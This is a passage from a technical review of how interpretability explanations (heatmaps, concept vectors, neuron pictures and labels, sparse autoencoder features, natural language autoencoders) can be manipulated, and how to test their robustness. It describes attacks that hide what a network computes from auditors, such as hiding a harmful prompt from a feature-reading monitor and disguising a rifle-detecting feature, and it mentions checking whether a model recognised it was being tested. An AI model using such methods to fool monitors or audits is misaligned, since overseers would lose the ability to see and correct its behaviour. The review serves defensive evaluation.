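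The activations had also moved much further from their original values than they did with Grad-CAM++, a common method. In VGG16's last feature block, their cosine similarity to the originals (1 means the same direction) was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for Grad-CAM++. Starting from a black image, the same optimisation made the networks classify it as the requested category in 93% to 100% of trials. When the researchers blocked any step that pushed an activation away from its original value, the success rate fell to about 0.1%.

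This experiment manipulated the grade given to heatmaps, not the heatmap of a fixed image, but it still matters for a robustness test. If an edit preserves the network's output but changes how the network computes it, a changed explanation may accurately describe the new computation, in which case the evaluator would be wrong to call it manipulated. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing the later activations as well as the outputs.

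Nobody knows how similar those activations need to be. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that their measure ranks methods but gives no threshold at which a difference becomes important. It also worked poorly on DeiT-Small, an image-classification transformer, where the optimised heatmaps kept 45% of their score and two ordinary methods kept 46% and 47%. One of their milder constraints passed the channel check on VGG16 but failed the black-image check 95% of the time, so one internal check may not be enough.

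Li and colleagues made a simpler check by training a linear probe, a small classifier applied to the language model's activations, to detect one property of each set of texts, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the edits, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This supports their claim that the edits barely affected the language model, but only for the property each probe detected. If an edit changed the subject of a harmful prompt from explosives to fraud, an explanation should reflect the change, but a probe for harmfulness could give the same result.

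### Scoring a changed explanation

The obvious score for comparing heatmaps, the distance between them as lists of numbers, works badly when a highlight moves slightly. If a heatmap has a single bright pixel, moving it one place to the right gives the same distance as moving it to the opposite corner.

Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from most to least important, so changes in overall brightness don't affect it. But it gives the thousands of background pixels as much weight as the few that matter. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, swapping the most important 1% of pixels with the least important 1% would still leave a rank correlation of 0.88.

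Counting the overlap among the most important items avoids this problem and also suits sparse autoencoders. Li and colleagues take the *k* most active features before and after an edit and divide the number in common by *k*. Others divide by the number of features that appear in either set. If 14 of 20 features survive, the first formula gives 0.70 and the second gives 0.54. Both formulas treat a switch from a "dogs" feature to a "puppies" feature as a complete loss. Features that never activate on any input cause a different error, because they look robust only because an attacker can't switch them on. Li and colleagues think this is the most likely reason one of their attacks consistently failed.

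If the explanations are written text, another language model can judge whether their meaning has changed. The judge may mistake a rewording for a new claim or overlook one "not" in a long paragraph. It helps to break the text into separate claims, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* does when judging faithfulness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* formalises a narrower test, a forced choice between a claim and its negation. The margin between the two can reveal a shift before the answer flips. However, a forced choice produces an answer even if the explanation never mentioned the subject.

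It is better to use separate scores than one combined score. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* scores utility, confabulation and writing quality separately, which would reveal an edit that adds false claims but leaves the prose just as fluent.

Reconstruction scores are a poor substitute for reading the explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites early work by Chalnev in which explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the encoding and decoding worked, not that the descriptions were good. A reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer may share a private code with it, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* distinguishes that reconstructor's score from the score of an independent one.

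Any automatic score used in the test also needs to be checked. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied common quality scores to sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. In many settings, the scores did not distinguish these autoencoders from ones for trained models. If an untrained network can score as well as a trained one, the score may well fail to reflect the damage done by a manipulation.

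A judge may also ignore the explanation and answer from the input alone. Anthropic included a control for this in an experiment where AI predictors judged whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The control predictor received only the transcript, while the others could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of the others did better than the control. In a robustness test, a judge like this might give the same mark before and after an attack because the explanation had no influence on its answer.

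### Controls

Many explanations are wrong before anyone alters the input. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA that started from implausible statements could hardly get worse, so a test that counted only new errors would rate it as extremely robust. The evaluator should record the error rate on unaltered inputs and count how often the explanation changes, whether or not it was right at first.

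Some explainers give different results each time they run. Two versions of Zhang and McMillan's heatmap method use random background colours, and the researchers ran each three times on the same images. The most important fifth of the pixels overlapped between runs by 0.91 for one version and 0.84 for the other. For the second version, an overlap of 0.84 after an edit would not be evidence of manipulation.

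Comparing adversarial edits with random or harmless changes of the same size shows how much of the effect depends on an adversary. Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word in each text with a synonym, producing 50 versions. On average, only 66% to 73% of the most active features remained among the most active. Deliberately chosen edits reduced this to roughly 20% to 30%, so a large part of the loss happens without an attacker. Switching individual features on or off did depend on an adversary, since synonyms never did this to the selected features and the chosen edits did so for most of them.

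The comparison of overlaps is not quite fair, however, because the search kept the best of up to 2,000 candidates for each position, whereas the synonym figure is an average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a famous example of this kind of mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for their number. The best of 2,000 random edits will likewise look far more damaging than the average one, so the control should get as many tries as the attack.

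If the test edits activations directly, the evaluator also needs to know whether a real input could produce the edited activations. The evaluator can measure the distance from each edited activation to the nearest real one and compare it with the usual distance between real neighbours. An edited activation that lies much further out is unlike anything the explainer was trained on, so a nonsensical explanation is to be expected. The same objection applies to Zhang and McMillan's channel check, since they acknowledge that switching channels off can put a network into an unnatural state.

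### A test record

Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide whether to pass customers' messages to a human agent, and a verbalizer gives the main reason for each decision. An evaluator wants to know whether customers could change the stated reason without changing the decision. The test covers 1,000 messages and allows one word to change in each. A search gets 50 tries per message, and so does a control that picks replacement words at random. For each message, the evaluator keeps the edit from the search that changes the explanation most while leaving the decision the same, and does likewise for the control. A judge model then decides whether the main reason is different.

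Before any edit, 8% of the stated reasons make false claims about the message, and rerunning the verbalizer on the same message changes the reason 4% of the time. Lee and colleagues want claims about a network's workings to be falsifiable, which here means setting the pass mark in advance. The explainer fails if the rate at which the search changes the reason exceeds the random control's rate by more than 10 percentage points.

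| | Same decision | Same decision, and KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with qualifying edits | 1,000 | 800 |
| Reason changed by search | 420 (42%) | 120 (15%) |
| Reason changed by random edits | 120 (12%) | 72 (9%) |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 30 points (26 to 34) | 6 points (3 to 9) |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

The verdict changes because many of the edits in the first column changed the model's behaviour. In one message, "I have spoken to my solicitor" became "I have spoken to my manager". The model still passed the message on, but the probability of this fell from 0.97 to 0.62, a divergence of 0.36 nats. The stated reason changed from a legal threat to an ordinary complaint, as it should have. The stricter criterion removes such edits, and it is the right choice if the shop wants to know why the model decided as it did. But 200 messages have no edits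 that meet it, so the pass does not apply to them.

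## Tests on heatmaps, concept vectors, neuron pictures and sparse features

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers tested most of the older activation-based explanations on image classifiers. Some of those networks, such as AlexNet and VGG19, are out of date, but researchers have since studied the same questions in language models. The experimenters varied widely in how strictly they held the network's behaviour constant. Some checked little more than accuracy, while others also tried to preserve the network's activations. Others left the network unchanged and altered only the example images that the explanation method relies on.

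### Heatmaps from retrained networks

Dombrowski and colleagues altered one photograph at a time. In the same year, Heo, Joo and Moon altered the network's weights instead, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. This can make the heatmaps misleading for every photograph, including ones the attacker has never seen. They retrained three ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) to keep classifying correctly while giving uninformative heatmaps under either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation. One version of the retraining made the heatmaps highlight the border of every picture, another lowered the scores of the pixels that had mattered most, and a third moved the heatmap's centre.

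The success rate was the share of 10,000 validation images that passed a threshold set for each version. For Grad-CAM, the rate was between 67% and 99.9%. For relevance propagation, it was between 52% and 99.9%, except for the border version on DenseNet121, where it was 27%. The networks' accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points, and never by more than 3.1.

It was harder to produce a specific false explanation. Heo and colleagues made test images containing both an elephant and a fire engine, and tried to swap the two heatmaps so that the explanation for "elephant" would highlight the fire engine. This worked on about 95% of 200 images for VGG19 with relevance propagation, but on almost none for DenseNet121.

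Retraining could have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new heatmap would be correct. To check this, the researchers disturbed each image's pixels in order of supposed importance and recorded how fast DenseNet121's score for the class fell. When the order came from the original heatmap, the score fell at almost the same rate in the original and retrained networks. When it came from the manipulated heatmap, the score fell more slowly than with a random order. The retrained network therefore still depended on roughly the same pixels, and the new heatmap pointed to the wrong ones. This is good evidence, but it covers only one network and one version of the manipulation.

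Their most alarming example has weaker support. The heatmap for a classifier of income data gave a lot of weight to race and sex. After retraining, the heatmap gave those two columns almost none, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier still used race and sex, since it might have learned to do as well from the other columns.

An auditor who computes two kinds of heatmap is more likely to notice manipulation. When Heo and colleagues retrained ResNet50 to mislead Grad-CAM, the manipulation also met the success threshold for relevance propagation on at most 5% of images. But retraining the network to mislead relevance propagation also misled Grad-CAM on 42% to 66% of images.

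The remedies for altered photographs gave mixed results here. Adversarial training did not stop Heo and colleagues from manipulating the heatmaps of a ResNet50. SmoothGrad did much better. VGG19 lost around ten percentage points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) before its SmoothGrad heatmaps looked convincingly wrong. An auditor would probably notice a loss of that size.

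*Fairwashing Explanations* later explained theoretically why retraining gives a model's owner so much freedom to change its explanations. Other researchers then applied the same approach to pictures of neurons, training a network for both normal outputs and a false explanation.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

A TCAV score measures how often a concept pushes a network towards a class. Let *a*(*x*) be the activation of image *x* at the chosen layer, *h* the rest of the network up to the score for the class, and *v* the concept vector. The sensitivity of *x* to the concept is

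*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

which is the rate at which the class score rises as the activation moves along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S*(*x*) is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.8, whether the sensitivities are large or tiny.

Because *v* comes from a separate set of example images, the score can change while the network and the zebra photographs stay the same. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* tests the effect of altering only the examples of the concept, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The experiments used an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of birds.

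Some alterations were meant to make an important concept look unimportant. In InceptionV1, the measured importance of "scaly" fell sharply for several classes of snake, but the effect depended on the layer. For "green snake", it was marginal at one layer and much larger at a deeper one, which is one reason to consider merging concept vectors across layers. Other alterations were meant to make an irrelevant concept look important. After the experimenters altered photographs of corgis, "corgi" appeared to matter for recognising honeycombs at every layer they examined. They repeated the measurements with 70 sets of random comparison images, so a lucky choice of comparison cannot explain the results.

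An attacker does not need access to the network being explained. The experimenters altered images of stripes using InceptionV1, then used them to test two other networks, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. With the original images, both networks appeared sensitive to stripes when classifying zebras, at all the layers shown, but neither did with the altered images.

These experiments measured average sensitivity. The standard TCAV score is the share of images with positive sensitivity, so the experiments do not show directly how far that score would move. If the sensitivity of every zebra image fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by 80% but the TCAV score would stay at 1.

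The images that do *not* show the concept matter just as much. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to compute *v*. One subtracts the average activation of the other images from that of the concept images. A newer one subtracts the average of all the images instead, which they show gives a vector in exactly the same direction. A third, ridge regression, gives nearly the same direction when its penalty on large weights is strong and the two sets are the same size. Multiplying *v* by a positive number cannot change the sign of any sensitivity, so the first two methods give the same score, and using one does not independently check the other.

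The choice of non-concept images can change a TCAV score from 1 to 0, even when researchers follow the method correctly. Suppose the activations have two entries, the concept images average (3, 1), and the gradient for every zebra photograph is (1, −1). If one researcher's non-concept images average (1, 1), then *v* = (2, 0), every sensitivity is 2, and the score is 1. If another researcher chooses non-concept images that average (3, −1), then *v* = (0, 2), every sensitivity is −2, and the score is 0.

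Schnoor and colleagues also present an attack using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They adjust the concept vector directly to push the sensitivities of three classes towards chosen signs, and show the results in histograms rather than reporting a success rate. They describe this attack as a worst case. The result is unsurprising because their objective has no term that keeps the vector separating concept images from the rest, and reversing any vector flips the sign of every sensitivity. The altered corgi photographs are stronger evidence, because an auditor could receive those images and compute the vector honestly.

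### Pictures of neurons

The photographs that activate a neuron most and the image that an optimiser generates for it should show the same feature, but an attacker can change one without changing the other.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, changed the pictures generated for neurons by adding units to the network. In Inception-V1, they could give the neurons of the last layer one another's pictures, or an arbitrary image such as the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy (how often the first guess is right) fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made the pictures of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, and accuracy did not change. The added units in ResNet-50 stayed at zero for natural images, so they did not affect the layer's original computation.

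Geirhos and colleagues treat this attack as a proof of concept and think such attacks may rarely be plausible. But they also found that generated pictures pass through an unmanipulated network along largely different paths from natural images, which casts doubt on what the pictures explain even without an attack. They also prove that generated pictures are guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, so the user must already know a lot about the network to have that guarantee.

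In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to change which real photographs activated its neurons most. They trained it to keep its original output probabilities, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In the fifth layer, retraining replaced nearly all of the top five photographs for the neurons they inspected. In another version, they made pictures of goldfish rank at the top for many neurons at once.

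However, retraining had also changed what the neurons responded to. The researchers ranked a large set of photographs by how strongly each activated a neuron, before and after retraining, and compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The average in the fifth layer was 0.53, so about 23% of pairs of photographs had swapped order. A different set of top photographs is therefore partly a correct description of the changed neuron.

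Applied to a single neuron, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. But switching the neuron off completely lowered it by only 0.2 points, so the network hardly needs this neuron, and measuring accuracy can't show whether the neuron still does the same job after the attack.

Their test on bias measured the relevant behaviour more directly. They took 200 neurons from AlexNet's second-to-last layer that an automatic tool had described in terms related to people, and retrained the network so that these neurons responded more evenly to men and women. The photographs that activated the neurons most became more balanced, and for one neuron the measure of balance almost doubled. But the classifier was about as unfair as before, so an auditor looking at the neurons would see an improvement that hardly affected the people being classified. Among people whose correct label was "baseball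 player", the gap between how often the network recognised men and women fell only from 77 to 73 percentage points.

Changing the top photographs left the generated pictures largely unchanged. One neuron's generated picture still suggested cats when most of its top photographs showed goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that generated pictures are robust, because they had not tried to attack those pictures.

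### Gradient Slingshots and its proposed defence

In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) attacked feature visualisations by changing only the network's weights because, they argue, an auditor who inspects the architecture can easily spot added units. To limit other effects, they penalised any change in the target layer's activations on real images. They penalised changes in the attacked feature, which is a single neuron or a direction in activation space, more heavily.

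The tests covered networks ranging from a small classifier of handwritten digits to large vision transformers. In ResNet-50, the aim was to make the picture for the "wolf spider" neuron look like a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The measured similarity to the target rose from 0.53 to 0.69 (1 is a perfect match), and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The generated pictures had a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the target photograph. Raising the similarity to 0.72 lowered accuracy to 71.5%.

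They checked whether the neuron still detected wolf spiders by computing its AUROC, the probability that it responds more strongly to a random image of a wolf spider than to a random image of something else. The AUROC was 1.00 before and after the manipulation.

Larger networks were easier to manipulate without losing much accuracy. Among 16 versions of one architecture, the smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy and the largest lost about 2. Bareeva and colleagues think a larger network has more capacity to memorise the target image. If this pattern holds more widely, the results on small, old classifiers understate how easily larger networks can be manipulated.

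Their case study shows how this could deceive an auditor. They built a weapon detector on top of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and trained the detector to classify assault rifles as "not a weapon". An auditor who generated a picture of the relevant feature would see a rifle, and could discover that the feature pushed the detector towards "not a weapon". After the manipulation, the picture would show a penguin instead. The detector still classified every assault rifle as "not a weapon", and it recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before.

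As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the real photographs that activate the feature most. Their attack preserves activations on real images, so those photographs should still show what the feature detects. For the rifle feature, the top 100 photographs before and after the attack had an overlap of 0.84 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), or about 91 shared photographs, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin. For the wolf spider feature, the overlap was 0.56, or about 72 shared photographs. A photograph of a Dalmatian rose to first place, but it was the only one of a Dalmatian in the top 100.

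An auditor should do this check, since it takes little effort. It needs suitable photographs, because rifles can't appear at the top of the list if the auditor's collection contains none. Bareeva and colleagues note that the method relies on labelled test data and may work less well on images unlike those in the training data. The auditor also won't have the original network, so she can't compute the overlap and has to judge whether the generated picture and the photographs look like the same thing.

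More seriously, an owner could change both a neuron's top photographs and its generated picture. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) introduced an attack that does this, called ProxPulse. They retrained AlexNet and ResNet-50, and AlexNet's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In the layers under attack, most neurons ended up with the same top photographs and almost the same generated picture. An auditor would be suspicious of identical pictures across a whole layer, but a subtler attack on one neuron might well pass a check that only compares the two kinds of picture.

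### Labels for neurons

Automatic tools can label a neuron from the images that activate it most. Network Dissection chooses a concept from a fixed list by how well the neuron's active regions overlap with that concept in labelled pictures, while MILAN writes a short phrase. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) kept the network unchanged and altered the "probing data", the images these tools use to find out what a neuron responds to.

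In their best-known result, slight random noise changed MILAN's labels for up to 28% of neurons in a deep layer of a VGG16 network that recognises places. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is too small to see. On the same layer, the same noise changed only about 6% of Network Dissection's labels. With noise of 0.05, the figures rose to 42% for MILAN and 18% for Network Dissection.

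The comparison depends partly on what counts as a new label. For Network Dissection, any different concept counts. For MILAN, a label counts as new if its similarity score with the old one falls below a cut-off, which the researchers chose after judging 500 pairs by hand. The 28% therefore includes some rewording that an auditor might not mind, such as "plants" to "green grass", along with changes that would certainly matter to her, such as "birds" to "human faces".

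Deliberate changes did far more damage than noise. Altering fewer than 10% of the images, with no pixel value moving by more than 4/255, changed 96% of Network Dissection's labels in the same layer of VGG16 and 99% in the last block of ResNet50. Giving a neuron a chosen false label was harder, and worked for 49% of the neurons in the VGG16 layer and 23% in the ResNet50 block. Labels for colours and textures were more stable than labels for objects and scenes.

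An auditor can reduce this risk by collecting the probing images herself. Srivastava and colleagues argue that she often can't, because no auditor has suitable data for every task, so she may have to accept images from the developer.

### Sparse features in language models

Since 2025, researchers have extended these tests to language models, where sparse autoencoders are now largely the tool used to identify what an activation contains. Li and colleagues changed a single token of the input, as described earlier, and grouped their tests by the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the list of active features as different as possible from the original, while in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make it resemble the list for a chosen, unrelated text. Either goal can apply to the whole list or to a single feature the attacker wants to switch on or off.

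The targeted tests are the most relevant to safety. In one dataset, the starting texts are harmful instructions and the targets are harmless requests, so a successful attack could hide a harmful prompt from a monitor that reads the features. The other datasets pair business news with sports news, positive with negative film reviews, and texts about art with texts about science. The language models were Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B.

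Li and colleagues report that the attacks worked in most scenarios and that the untargeted edits displaced most of the top features. For the targeted tests, they chose pairs of texts that shared fewer than 30% of their active features, or 35% for the smallest model. In the example they highlight, replacing one token doubled the overlap. An overlap that started below 30% would still be below 60% after doubling, so a large part of the feature list would still differ from the target's.

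Changing one token is also a substantial edit to a short text. It replaces 5% to 10% of a harmful instruction, which is 10 to 20 tokens long, and 20% of a five-token news headline. The altered corgi photographs, by contrast, were almost indistinguishable from the originals. These results don't establish whether a one-token edit would have a similar effect on a prompt of several thousand tokens, which matters more for a deployed chatbot. Li and colleagues conjecture that transcoders and crosscoders, two relatives of the sparse autoencoder, have the same weakness.

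### What stayed the same inside the network

The studies give very different assurances that only the explanation changed.

| Study | What changed | Check on outputs | Check on the inside of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | Weights | Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points | Same pixels mattered, in one network |
| *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* | Concept images | None needed | Network untouched |
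| Schnoor and colleagues | Concept vector | None needed | Network untouched |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Added units | Accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points | Added units silent on natural images, in ResNet-50 |
| Nanfack and colleagues, 2023 | Weights | Accuracy fell by under 0.5 points | Neurons' rankings of photographs shifted |
| Nanfack and colleagues, 2024 | Weights | Accuracy fell by under 1 point | Rankings mostly kept in one layer, not in another |
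| Bareeva and colleagues | Weights | Accuracy fell by about 1 point | Training penalised changes in activations |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Probing images | None needed | Network untouched |
| Li and colleagues | One input token | None on the model's replies | Probes gave similar results |

Bareeva and colleagues criticise ProxPulse because its training protects the network's outputs but not its activations, so it may have altered how the network works as well as the explanation. The results partly support this criticism. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the neurons kept most of their original ranking of photographs, with an average *τ* of 0.75. In the fourth layer, *τ* was −0.28, which means that almost two thirds of all pairs of photographs had swapped order. Those neurons now responded differently to the photographs, so a new picture of them was not necessarily false.

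Gradient Slingshots is therefore stronger evidence that pictures of neurons can mislead, though its manipulation did not perfectly preserve the original feature either. The rifle feature became slightly better at picking out penguins (its AUROC for them rose from 0.50 to 0.62). Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on internal representations needs more analysis.

When an attack changes an explanation but not the network, unstable neurons in the network can still be part of the cause. When Srivastava and colleagues altered a photograph of a bus, the "bus" neuron did respond less to it. The new label described the neuron's response to the altered photographs fairly well but was wrong about ordinary ones. A network with more stable neurons might have kept its labels under the same tool. The sparse autoencoder results are more direct evidence of a fault in the explainer, subject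 to the limits of the probes discussed earlier.

Deeper layers were generally easier to manipulate. Nanfack and colleagues had much less success with AlexNet's first two layers, whose neurons respond to edges and colours. They suggest that removing these basic filters would deprive later layers of information they need. Random noise also changed few or none of Network Dissection's labels in the early layers of VGG16. This is a problem for auditors because deep layers represent people, weapons and other things that an audit is likely to be about.

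Circuits, the parts of a network across several layers that contribute most to a chosen neuron, at first resisted ProxPulse. After the attack on AlexNet's fifth layer, the circuit that Nanfack and colleagues examined kept at least half of its channels in each earlier layer. When they kept only the most important 30% of the connections, the neuron's generated picture again resembled the original. They then designed a second attack aimed at circuits, which largely changed which connections appeared important while keeping AlexNet's accuracy about the same. This attack worked on one circuit at a time, but was less successful at changing several together without losing accuracy.

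## Drawing an explanation from several activations

Attacks on several circuits at once were less successful than attacks on one, so an explanation built from several activations may also be harder to manipulate. The protection depends on how many of the activations the attacker can influence and how the explainer combines them.

### Ways to combine activations

The activations can come from different inputs, as in SmoothGrad, or from different layers or tokens. For language models, using different layers or tokens is more convenient because a single run of the model produces all the activations.

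One option is to average the activations and explain the mean. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trained an NLA that could take the mean over windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens, mainly to cover long transcripts with less compute. It rescales each activation to length 1 before averaging. This also happens to limit an attacker, because replacing one activation in a window of *w* tokens moves the mean at that layer by at most 2/*w*, however large the replacement.

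Another option is to explain each activation separately and combine the results. To test whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations indicated this awareness. Under this rule, an attacker can cause a false alarm by altering one explanation, but to hide real awareness she must alter every explanation that mentions it. A majority rule makes it harder to plant a false claim, since the attacker must add it to 26 of the 50 explanations, but easier to hide a true one. If a true claim appears in 30 explanations, removing it from five is enough.

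The third option is to train one model to use all the activations together. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes three such NLAs. One reads 28 layers at a single token, another adds a weighted summary of all the earlier tokens, and the third reads 12 consecutive tokens. These designs were meant to make the explanations more informative, and the experiments did not include an attacker.

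### The linear example with four activations

In the linear example, an attacker could move the explainer's reading by 0.8*ε* without changing the output, where *ε* was the length of the change to the activation. Suppose the explainer now reads four activations in the same way and reports the mean. Each activation has its own output, which depends only on its first neuron and must stay fixed. If the attacker changes the second neuron of activation *i* by *dᵢ*, the mean reading moves by

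0.8 × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄) / 4

The largest possible shift depends on what the attacker is allowed to change.

| What the attacker can change | Best choice | Largest shift with four activations | Largest shift with *n* activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activation, by up to *ε* | *ε* on that activation | 0.2*ε* | 0.8*ε*/*n* |
| All of them, with a shared budget of *ε* | *ε*/2 on each | 0.4*ε* | 0.8*ε*/√*n* |
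| All of them, by up to *ε* each | *ε* on each | 0.8*ε* | 0.8*ε* |

The shared budget limits the square root of the summed squares of the four changes. Splitting it evenly gives √(4 × (*ε*/2)²) = *ε*.

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for a language model. Each token's activation depends on all the tokens before it, so changing one word early in a prompt can shift every later activation, with no fixed limit on the combined size of the shifts. An owner who retrains the weights can also affect every activation. In either case, averaging gives no protection if the attacker can push all the readings the same way. The top row fits an attacker who can edit values inside the running software, but only at one point.

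Averaging also weakens the signal the explainer detects. Suppose one activation has a reading of 2 for stripes and the other three have readings of 0, so the mean is 0.5. If an attacker alters only the first activation, bringing its reading down to 0 takes a change of length 2.5, and so does bringing the mean down to 0, so averaging gives no extra protection. If she can alter all four activations, she needs a combined change of length only 1.25. Averaging can therefore make the attack easier when a fact shows up in just one activation.

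An explainer that learns to read several activations may weight them unequally. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the largest shifts in the table become 0.56*ε*, about 0.58*ε* and 0.8*ε*. This explainer reads four activations but is not much harder to manipulate than one that reads a single activation. An evaluator should therefore measure how much each activation contributes instead of counting the activations.

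### More outputs to keep fixed

Using several activations can also limit an attacker, because she has to keep more outputs fixed. Suppose a change to the prompt shifts two activations by the same vector *δ*. One activation's output depends only on its first neuron, and the other's depends only on its second. Keeping both outputs fixed requires *δ*₁ = 0 and *δ*₂ = 0, so the attacker can change only the third neuron. The explainer ignores that neuron, so neither reading can change. If only the first output had to stay fixed, both readings could change by 0.8*ε*.

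This protection is much weaker if she can shift the two activations independently. The change to the second activation then only has to leave that activation's second neuron unchanged, so the second reading can move by 0.6*ε* and the mean of the two readings by 0.7*ε*.

The benefit of using several activations also depends on which outputs the inspector compares. In a language model, activations at different tokens feed into the predictions of different later words, so comparing whole replies imposes many conditions, while comparing only a final yes or no imposes very few. The inspector could compare whole replies even if the explanation came from a single activation, so some of the benefit comes from the stricter check on behaviour and does not require a new explainer.

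### Averaging heatmaps

The earliest tests of combined explanations applied several heatmap methods to one image. This differs slightly from combining several activations, since all the methods explain the same run of the network. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposed averaging their heatmaps as a defence. It hypothesised that an attack on one method would not carry over well to another, because these attacks exploit places where the gradient changes sharply.

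A year later, *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) compared the average with four individual methods on 100 samples. The average did best on all three measures of the attack's effect, where lower scores are better. It scored 0.54 on the measure based on correlation, while the individual methods scored between 0.74 and 0.82. On the overlap among the most important 10% of pixels, it scored 0.24, compared with 0.40 to 0.49. On squared error, it was only slightly better than the best individual method (0.89 against 0.92). Even though the average included the method under attack, it was less affected by the attack than the other individual methods were.

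These results are encouraging for cases where the attacker expects the inspector to use only one method. But an average of heatmaps is itself a heatmap, so an attacker who knows how it is computed can use it as *h* in the search that Dombrowski and colleagues ran. An attack on one method can also affect another. Heo and colleagues found that their manipulation of relevance propagation often made Grad-CAM's heatmaps misleading too.

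### Merging concept vectors across layers

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) merges concept vectors from many layers of an image classifier to address a known weakness of TCAV, that the importance it assigns to a concept varies a lot with the layer. In GoogleNet, for example, the score of "dotted" for zebras averaged 0.463 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.218.

They merge the vectors in three steps:

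1. For each layer, an autoencoder compresses the concept vector to a common size (4,096 numbers for GoogleNet), since layers differ in how many neurons they have.
2. A second network pulls together the compressed vectors that represent the same concept at different layers. It pushes them away from vectors computed from two random sets of images, which represent no concept.
3. A third network uses attention to weigh the layers against one another and fuses their vectors into one global vector.

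He and colleagues score a concept at a given layer by converting the global vector back into a vector for that layer and computing the TCAV score as usual. The standard deviation for "dotted" fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because training in the third step directly penalises differences between the layers' scores. A second penalty, for consistency, keeps the merged vector close to the original ones. When He and colleagues removed the consistency penalty, the scores for "striped" fell to about 0.5 at every layer, roughly what a meaningless direction would give. The layers agreed almost perfectly, but their scores contained no information about stripes. Even with the penalty, the merged scores for zebras in ResNet50V2 were 0.597 for both "striped" and "zigzagged", although He and colleagues regard zigzags as irrelevant to zebras.

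The robustness test used the attack from *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*. It altered the example pictures of dots so that their activations at one GoogleNet layer, mixed5a, moved closer to those of stripes. A successful attack would make dots look important for recognising zebras.

| Score of "dotted" for zebras | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors, attacked layer | 0.52 | 0.96 | 84.61% |
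| Separate vectors, mean of layers | 0.46 | 0.75 | 61.77% |
| Merged vector, attacked layer | 0.38 | 0.49 | 28.49% |
| Merged vector, mean of layers | 0.37 | 0.53 | 42.63% |

The scores match the percentages, allowing for rounding. The mean rose by 0.16 with the merged vector and by 0.29 with separate ones, so merging removed nearly half of the attack's effect. The difference could matter in practice because a score of 0.75 suggests that dots help the network recognise zebras, while 0.53 suggests that they make almost no difference.

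However, merging also seems to have spread the effect across layers. With the merged vector, the score rose less at the attacked layer (0.11) than on average (0.16), so it rose more in at least some other layers. With separate vectors, the score rose more at the attacked layer than on average.

All these figures come from one concept, one class, one network and one attacked layer, and He and colleagues give no margin of error. They reasonably call the experiment a case study. Their result is a reason to try merging on more concepts, but the attack they tested targeted the single-layer method. An attacker who knew about the merging could alter the pictures to shift the global vector itself, and He and colleagues did not test how well the method would withstand this attack.

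### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

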